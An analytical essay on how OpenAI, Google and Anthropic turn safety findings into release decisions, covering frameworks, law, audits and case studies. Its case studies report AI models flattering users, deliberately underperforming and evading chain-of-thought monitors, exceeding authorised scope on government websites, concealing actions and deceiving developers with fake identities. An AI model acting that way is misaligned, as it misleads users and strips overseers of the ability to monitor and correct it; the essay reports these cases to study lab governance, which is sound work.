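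Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's possible harm to the economy. According to the report, at least two members of the company's economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

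OpenAI had published awkward findings before. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to the internal concerns by telling staff in a message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as a company putting AI into the world it also had to take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions. A spokesperson told Wired that the team did rigorous analysis, including on where AI might cause disruption.

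Kwon's argument is a good reason to do more than publish, but not to publish less. A government planning for unemployment needs the estimate whether or not OpenAI also offers a training course. Outsiders will find this kind of influence harder to prove than what happened at Google in 2020. Researchers know when a manager blocks their finished paper, and they can leak the draft. But if a manager steers economists towards more cheerful questions, nobody writes the paper, and the economists themselves may disagree about whether anything improper happened.

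### Counting what companies publish

Two groups have tried to measure the result by counting publications across many companies. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked for research that critically examines the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. They analysed more than 6 million articles and 32 million patent citations. In a later version of the work, they found that only 34.5% of 519 firms had published any such research. Leading AI companies published much less of it than of ordinary AI research, and covered a narrower range of topics than universities did.

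Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies' AI patents rarely cite responsible AI research, and took this as a sign that the research has little influence on commercial technology. This evidence is weaker than the rest of their findings. Inventors cite earlier work largely to show what is new about an invention, and a company that decides against a product because of a study of bias has nothing to patent. The researchers also said that firms may do more responsible AI research than they disclose.

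Strauss and colleagues studied fewer organisations in more detail. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. They credited each organisation according to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

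They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. Both figures are low, and the gap is small given the paper's claim that companies are severely neglectful. Companies even devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with the universities' 12%.

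The gap between universities and companies varied by subject. After adjusting for authorship, the universities had a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but they had 53 on misinformation to the companies' 8, and 53 on medicine to the companies' 9. On accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, the numbers were close, at 28 and 24. Customers notice wrong answers and may stop paying, so a company has a commercial reason to study them. It has less reason to publish research on how persuasive its chatbot is. This fits Strauss and colleagues' argument that business incentives shape what companies research, although they also blamed the influence of people worried about existential risk.

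Other researchers rely heavily on what companies publish, so what companies leave out matters more. The companies' papers had 119,845 citations, compared with 78,858 for the universities'. In safety and reliability, companies got most of their citations for work on aligning and testing models, while universities were far more prominent in research on ethics and bias.

The keyword search probably missed some relevant work. Its terms for effects on users' behaviour included "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", but none covered loneliness or emotional dependence. It found 6 company papers on these effects, none on addiction or relationships with chatbots. The search could easily have missed Phang and colleagues' study of emotional use of chatbots, which OpenAI conducted with the MIT Media Lab and released in March 2025, the last month of the sample.

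Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, which are the main public record of some kinds of testing. A later count by the same rules would not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card. Launch recommendations, internal memos and Google's 350 red-teaming exercises don't appear in any database of papers either. The gap between the work done and the papers published is largest for content moderation. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although every large chatbot company does this work daily.

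Publication counts can also make a company look better than it is. A lab could publish ten careful papers on chatbots that flatter their users while still selling a chatbot that does this. To find out whether the research had any effect, an outsider would need to know what the team recommended before each launch and what the company then did. Google could give part of the answer without revealing secrets by publishing how many of its launch reviews led to a change or a delay.

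## How a finding is supposed to reach a release decision

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published some of their rules for reporting worrying test results to the people who decide on a launch. The rules are much more detailed for catastrophic risks than for everyday harms.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board |
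| Google | Expert reviewers, plus the AGI Futures Council on long-term questions | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum for models, and separate reviews for applications | Unclear from Google's account of the forum |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and sometimes outside reviewers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one special case |

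### OpenAI's advisory group

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's frontier safety framework, its published rules on dangerous capabilities. Staff run automated tests on every model it covers before release. A model that reaches the score set in advance for a test may have reached a capability threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments.

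The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as testing by human experts. If the model has crossed it, staff also need a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each with protections, and assesses the risk that remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger safeguards or different launch conditions. For example, it might suggest offering a model with advanced biology skills only to vetted laboratories. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

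At OpenAI, the chief executive or his designate makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group's participation, since the company specifies that the group can't "filibuster". This rule makes sense, because otherwise the group could block a launch by never finishing its work, without having to defend that choice. But the rule also lets an executive go ahead before the group has made a recommendation, which may be easier to explain afterwards than rejecting one.

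OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so someone who recommends delaying a release may soon need the same executives to reappoint her. OpenAI says it uses short terms to keep bringing in new perspectives. The company also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, with some limits for very sensitive information, so if they learn that the group opposed a launch, they can at least ask why it went ahead.

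The group does make some decisions itself. It approves the threat models behind the thresholds, and it has the final say when staff aren't sure whether the framework covers a model. This second power could matter a lot for a product update that looks minor, because nobody has to write a Capabilities Report if the group decides the framework doesn't apply.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the executives' decisions and require reports from them, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The power to overrule is most useful before a launch, because OpenAI can't take back instructions that a model has already given to someone, even if it withdraws the model from sale.

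OpenAI can also relax its required safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and still protect the public better than the competitor does. So if a researcher shows that a planned safeguard is missing, OpenAI could respond that it is no longer necessary because of another company's launch.

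The procedure is weaker during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no monitoring running on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to assess a model partway through development only if the company's forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk at that stage, so underestimating a model again would also mean less scrutiny.

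In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework and required a new kind of monitoring for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. According to Constantin, classifiers check every token (a small unit of text that a model processes) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release.

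Two weeks after that announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI has since described more of its pre-launch checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, which sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, staff contain models in isolated computer environments. Once employees start using a model, staff test its alignment and monitor it closely. After release, they protect against misuse and misalignment at scale. Someone therefore has to decide when a model is safe enough for employees to use, and an adviser who hears about a problem only when the launch is near is too late to influence that decision.

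### Google's forums and councils

Google reviews models in its Launch Review forum. It reviews applications separately, through centralised risk reviews by experts and sometimes a forum for a particular type of application. A finding about Gemini's ability to answer questions about pathogens should therefore go to the model forum, while a finding about an app that stores details of users' private troubles should go to a product review.

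Some problems involve both the model and the product. Users may become dependent on a chatbot because the model is warm and the app remembers everything they have told it. The model forum could reasonably approve the model because the model has no memory of its own, and the product reviewers could approve the memory feature because it works as planned. To catch the problem, someone would have to review the two together.

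Google doesn't name the forum's members in its description of these reviews, or explain how anyone could appeal a decision. A forum may be harder for one impatient executive to pressure than a single decision-maker. But because outsiders don't know who the members are, they can't tell whether any of them would lose from a delay.

The AGI Futures Council has no role in approving launches, though its long-term remit includes technical safety and international standards. Some of Alphabet's directors sit on it, so they can hear about a danger that develops slowly without waiting for executives to tell them.

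Under the February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a suitable governance body had to approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold, an early warning that it might soon have a dangerous capability. Google gave as examples the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, which also reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. The company could choose the body, so a researcher with an alarming result couldn't tell from the published rules whose approval it would need.

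### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, relies on regular risk reports. Internal experts assess the risks and draft each report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments then go to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy. They decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop and release models.

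The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision. They also get the internal feedback, which makes it harder for the two decision-makers to hide a disagreement among the experts. At least 200 employees get the full report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until July, the company had promised the full version to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if Amodei and the officer disagree.

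Models often come out between risk reports, so the officer's duties also include approving relevant development and release decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments.

The board and the trust must approve a risk report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other companies' models. Requiring wider approval makes sense because this argument becomes easier to make as the industry becomes more dangerous. If three companies already sell models that can help someone make a pathogen, a fourth can say that its model changes little, and each of the other three can say the same. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people whose power this rule limits could also decide whether it applies.

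Anthropic adopted most of this approach on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the first version, from 2023, it had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In a later version of the policy, the company acknowledged that a model might need stronger safeguards before they were ready, and promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

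Since February, Anthropic has distinguished between the protections it plans to provide regardless of what its competitors do and the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to the stronger ones on its own, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still makes some promises to delay models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, but they depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely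 situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. A company can always choose to pause, so the addition gives employees no new commitment to hold Anthropic to.

Before the revision, a researcher with a bad result could point to a required safeguard that was missing. Now the decision-makers have to explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks, and a missing safeguard is one consideration among many. The new approach is better suited to dangers that nobody listed in advance, because the report has to assess overall risk, but it also makes it easier for Amodei and the officer to persuade themselves to launch.

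Anthropic (2026) said the aims of the rewrite included greater transparency and accountability. Under later changes, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since 29 April, and the company needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company has loosened its fixed commitments and made it easier for a few independent people to inspect its reasoning.

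### Where a finding about social effects would go

OpenAI's Capabilities Reports wouldn't include the earlier finding about a chatbot that encourages users who have stopped taking their psychiatric medication, because it falls outside the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks. The Safety Advisory Group would have no duty to discuss it.

With hundreds of millions of users, even a rare effect could still seriously injure thousands of people, the scale OpenAI uses to define severe harm. But the company could argue that people were able to find bad medical advice in 2021, or that the harm is neither immediate nor impossible to remedy. Either argument would be enough to keep the harm out of the framework.

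OpenAI might well catch the problem anyway, since it tests its models on difficult conversations about mental health. But the framework doesn't specify which executive has to respond when a model fails such a test, or how bad the failure must be to stop a launch.

Anthropic says that its policy covers only catastrophic risks, and refers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns. Neither provides an equivalent procedure. The Usage Policy tells customers what they may do with Claude, which is little help when Claude's own behaviour harms a customer. The research can reveal such harm, but publishing a finding doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

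Google comes closest to a common procedure for near-term harms and long-run risks. Before a launch, it assesses a wide range of risks, and its content policies cover child safety, sexual content, dangerous content and medical information. The medication problem would fall under medical information. Unlike OpenAI, Google also has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, though that threshold is still at the research stage.

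Labs have some reason to treat social effects differently. If every launch had to wait for a month-long trial of emotional dependence, they would release far fewer models or run very poor trials.

But a lab can specify who must respond to these findings without blocking launches. For instance, it could decide that if a usage study finds signs of severe dependence in more than a set share of users, a named executive must answer the researchers in writing within 30 days. The share would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is a limit of thousands of deaths or injuries. The executive could still decide to do nothing, but would have to give a reason. This modest change would give a team such as Societal Impacts a right to an answer, which it seems to lack.

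### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry out these steps. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

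The law lets each company choose who makes the decision. A chief executive can have the final say over his advisers, as OpenAI's does, as long as the company describes its process and follows it. Employees and regulators can then hold the company to that description, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep it vague and therefore harder to violate.

SB 53 also protects employees who report problems if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. A company may not punish these employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous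 internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform the company's officers and directors every quarter.

A biologist who discovered that executives had ignored their published procedure for a dangerous model would have good whistleblower protection, but a social scientist who studied the medication problem probably wouldn't. Her job doesn't involve critical safety incidents, and the law defines catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident, so a thousand injuries in a thousand separate conversations might not count. She would have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mainly protect people who report illegal conduct.

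Anthropic's own rules may help her more. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, including those that don't involve catastrophic risks. Staff can also report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and at least one executive who receives the reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the company wouldn't breach that policy by ignoring her finding and launching anyway, so the reporting channel would be of little use to her.

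The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers how a company should organise itself in more detail than SB 53 does. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must make particular people responsible for managing severe risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and overseeing it at board level. Someone must also assure the board, or another independent body, that the process is adequate. The manager who handles a risk should not be the only person telling the directors that it is under control.

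To meet these requirements, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. An American company in the group is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. For more detail on who decides about deployment, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives the final decision to the chief executive or his designate. OpenAI doesn't explain what the Irish directors could do if they disagreed with him.

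OpenAI also has to reassess the governance framework at least once a year and write a plan for correcting any failure to follow the European code. Its legal department manages changes to the framework, and the board's safety committee and the Irish directors see the important ones. The head of Preparedness is among those who can propose a change, though by August OpenAI had spread Preparedness work across several teams. A framework that assigns responsibilities to named posts can quickly go out of date when a company reorganises.

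European law gives findings about social effects a limited way to influence release decisions. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice have to consider such risks in addition to the four they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company could conclude that emotional dependence isn't severe enough to include, but it would have to consider the question and record its answer.

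### Checking that a company followed its own rules

Large companies normally use internal auditors to find out whether their controls work. The auditors are employees, but they report to the board rather than to the executives whose work they check. To test OpenAI's procedure, they could take a recent launch and see whether the Safety Advisory Group had the Safeguards Report before it made its recommendation, and whether the chief executive had the recommendation before he decided. They could also ask the people who tested the model whether the report reflected their results fairly.

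Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) argues that internal auditors could find weak risk management, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. It also acknowledges that they would slow the company down, that senior managers could gain influence over them, and that they would help only if they could recognise bad practice. This last problem is serious for AI, because an auditor with a background in finance can confirm that the advisory group met on schedule without noticing that the biology test was far too easy.

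Anthropic has committed to regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy. About once a year, it also commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed its main procedures. The outside review does not assess whether the decisions were right, so a bad decision that followed the procedures would pass.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a review had found several failures to meet the letter of its policy. The company had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and tests in one area weren't designed to show that the model was as far below the danger level as the policy required. The company judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

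The late tests were probably harmless, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting to them. The weak testing techniques matter more, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. After the review, Anthropic also changed its policy to lengthen the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter deadline led to rushed testing, which is plausible. But a company can always comply if it can rewrite any rule it finds difficult, so its reasons for each change need as much scrutiny as its breaches.

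Outside reviewers can also examine whether a decision was right. When Anthropic arranges a full external review, the reviewers receive an almost complete version of the risk report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning, conclusions and the company's redactions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. They must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

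These are good terms, but Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Amodei and the officer have normally approved it by then. A critical review would therefore usually arrive too late to inform the original decision, though it could still persuade the company to change course.

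OpenAI keeps more discretion. It will arrange independent tests of a model's capabilities if it thinks a launch deserves deeper testing and such tests are available and feasible. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence. Since OpenAI decides when to involve outsiders, they are most likely to be missing when the company has wrongly concluded there is nothing to worry about.

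An embedded assessor would see evidence that no published document can provide, because she would work inside the lab for weeks or months with access similar to an employee's. She could compare drafts, ask testers what they had left out, and find out whether a warning had become milder on its way to the chief executive.

A visiting assessor would still depend on the company for access, and confidentiality rules might prevent her from publishing her most important finding. She might also become reluctant to criticise people she had worked beside every day. A three-month visit would cover only decisions made in that time, so the company could postpone a difficult one until she left. It would help if an independent body chose the assessor and the dates, and if she could take serious concerns straight to the board.

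Researchers with no access can compare what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process, including who makes decisions, who can challenge them and whether anyone audits the results.

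Overall scores for the 12 frameworks ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across them would have scored 52%, so companies could improve substantially by copying competitors. Nearly all the companies failed to put a number on how much risk they would tolerate, or to say which capabilities would make them pause development. Without such limits, almost any release decision is compatible with a company's framework, which makes the decision hard to check afterwards.

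The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. They are also somewhat out of date, since Anthropic has rewritten its framework and OpenAI has announced that it will do the same. A bigger limitation is that Stelling and colleagues scored only documents. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph on internal audit without giving its auditors any work, and even excellent auditors would earn it no credit if the document didn't mention them.

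## Releases that findings changed, and releases they did not

A company can publish an excellent procedure and still launch on schedule whatever its testers find. Outsiders can judge whether findings change anything only from the few cases where they know roughly what the staff found and what the company did next. Four of the five cases here come from OpenAI, which has explained some of its decisions in unusual detail and whose staff have talked to reporters about others.

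### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's testers found nothing in GPT-4o that barred its release under the company's rules at the time. In July 2024, however, The Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week before the launch on 13 May. The company's leaders wanted to keep to that date, and staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests were complete. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

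OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. So both sides describe a rush but disagree about whether it did any damage. A week may have been enough to run every planned test, but it left little time to investigate an unexpected result. SecureBio, by contrast, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release in 2026, early enough for OpenAI to supply a corrected version.

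### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its replies were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. These testers are experienced model designers who talk at length with each new version, in sessions the company calls vibe checks. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say when they commented or who made the final decision. It says only that "we" had to choose between the testers' subjective impressions and good results elsewhere, and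 launched because the users who had tried the model liked it.

OpenAI finished rolling out its GPT‑4o update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure could have affected many people.

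The way OpenAI trained the update makes the decision to launch look worse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, it gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to collect thumbs-up ratings will usually do well on a test that counts them, so this result was weak evidence against the testers' case. Passing a separate test for flattery would have been much stronger evidence, but OpenAI had no such test in its launch process.

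OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, and a month earlier it and MIT had released their study of emotional use of ChatGPT. But OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-launch checks did not yet draw on its research into emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot reflects a user's attitudes back. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases.

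Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and users seemed happy. Its account of overruling its own experts is credible in outline, because the company had no obvious reason to invent it. The account is less useful for judging how forcefully the testers objected, because "slightly off" is OpenAI's summary of what they said.

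### The slowdown of August 2026

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It told the public the next day, four weeks before it released the model. The announcement didn't name the testers or the person who decided how to respond. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards while a model at the Critical level was being developed.

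OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. A White House official confirmed that the company had told the government it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). As of 18 August, many of the paused jobs hadn't resumed, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to more secure systems first.

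Astra came out on 3 September, a few weeks late and with a Critical rating. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that only a small group of testers, including the US government, would get the model's most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more. In one cyber test, it refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

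It's harder to say how much of the slowdown the finding caused, because the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra, had happened only weeks earlier. After the break-in, OpenAI immediately paused some work on its research computers, and for two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this first halt to July, before the Astra finding. In the week of the finding, but before OpenAI announced it, a member of the company's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

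OpenAI's explanations don't quite match. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Two weeks later, a spokesperson said Astra was late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The break-in probably caused the general pause, while the finding caused the extra restrictions on Astra.

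The slowdown was expensive, which is some evidence that it was more than symbolic. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so when it limited Astra's cyber features, it held back something it badly wanted to sell.

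OpenAI released Astra despite also finding that the model could be hard to monitor. Staff often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

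OpenAI argued that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol did. That defence is reasonable, but it relies on the model behaving well when staff were becoming less able to check whether it did. The Preparedness Framework sets levels for dangerous abilities but not for how hard a model may be to monitor. It therefore required OpenAI to act on the cyber finding, but the company could disclose the monitoring problem on launch day and promise to keep investigating.

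### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, in October 2026. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised and whether it reported its actions properly. The two faults are worse together. If an agent deletes files it was told to leave alone and admits it, the user can at least restore them from a backup, but if it conceals the deletion, the user may not find out until the backup has gone too.

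OpenAI delayed a model because of concerns among its researchers, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had reportedly become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when a program crashes, but persistence is also a danger. Jain explained the decision publicly, but it's unclear whether she made it or recommended it to someone more senior.

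*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the company confirmed it later that day. News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or scrapped it. Both were partly right, because the company dropped the release but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later.

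The decision came after the company disclosed on 25 September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Within hours of the disclosure, it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. Condon described growing pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down. A few weeks after the disclosure, the company would have found it very hard to defend launching a model that was more likely to exceed its instructions, even if the test results had been only slightly worse than before.

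Some people suspected that OpenAI had scrapped Astra 6.1 as a publicity stunt. Jasper Jackson considered this in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) and found it unconvincing. He pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and to users who promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI also had to drop the model just before its annual developer conference, where a company would normally want something new to show.

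Jackson objected that a private company shouldn't make this decision alone, because it has strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market and its competitors may be less careful. On the day the news broke, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for 25 days. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. OpenAI had tested Astra before its release and found it better aligned than Sol.

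The two sets of tests may have measured different things, and the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Still, a company that acts on its findings can release a dangerous model if its tests miss the danger. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, made a broader complaint in an essay five days after the shelving. According to 720 The Voice's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), he argued that repeated failures of safety controls were common in the industry and that AI developers needed standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants. The company replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage.

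### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, only to selected partners, a decision that resembles the Astra case. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos more widely. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

The restriction may have resulted from the work of the Frontier Red Team, which studies cyber threats. Anthropic wrote that such analysis can change its releases, but it didn't identify a particular finding, say how long before the launch the team reported it, or describe what the company would otherwise have done. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have reached the same decision after talking with the engineers who built the model.

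There is good evidence of what Anthropic did, but little evidence that an assessment team caused it. A restricted release could also have commercial advantages, such as time to learn what large customers will pay for. The safety reasons could still be sincere, but a possible commercial motive makes it harder to estimate how much the team influenced the decision.

### Comparing the decisions

OpenAI's four decisions can be compared more closely.

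| Release | Evidence | Existing rule | Earlier harm | Cost of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Hurried tests that found no bar to release | Yes, for catastrophic risks | None cited | Missing a planned launch | Launched on time |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' unease against good user metrics | None for sycophancy | None cited | Probably small | Launched, then withdrawn within days |
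| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Test results and expert judgement | Yes, the Critical level | Yes, from other OpenAI models | High | Delayed and restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse results on two tests | A general promise to block launches over deception | Yes, from other OpenAI agents | High | Not released |

The people testing GPT-6.1 Astra had two sets of results, but OpenAI also relied partly on expert judgement when it slowed the model, and "cannot rule out" is a statement of uncertainty. The testers in April 2025 had only an impression, and the company treated their uncertainty differently. They had to show that something was wrong, which they couldn't do, whereas with Astra anyone who wanted to carry on as before had to show that the model was below the Critical level.

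A rule written before anyone has a launch date to protect can settle who has to prove what, and it gives testers something to cite besides their own opinion. But a rule about dangerous results is of little use if staff don't have time to find them. OpenAI already had a first version of its Preparedness Framework when it tested GPT-4o in 2024, and the testers still got only a week.

OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over deception may have helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stopping the release was consistent with the promise, and before the promise OpenAI had used tests for deception mainly to track progress. But OpenAI made many other changes in the 16 months between the promise and the stopped release. For instance, by September 2026 it required models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them internally, and these tests may have mattered more than a promise about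 ChatGPT's personality.

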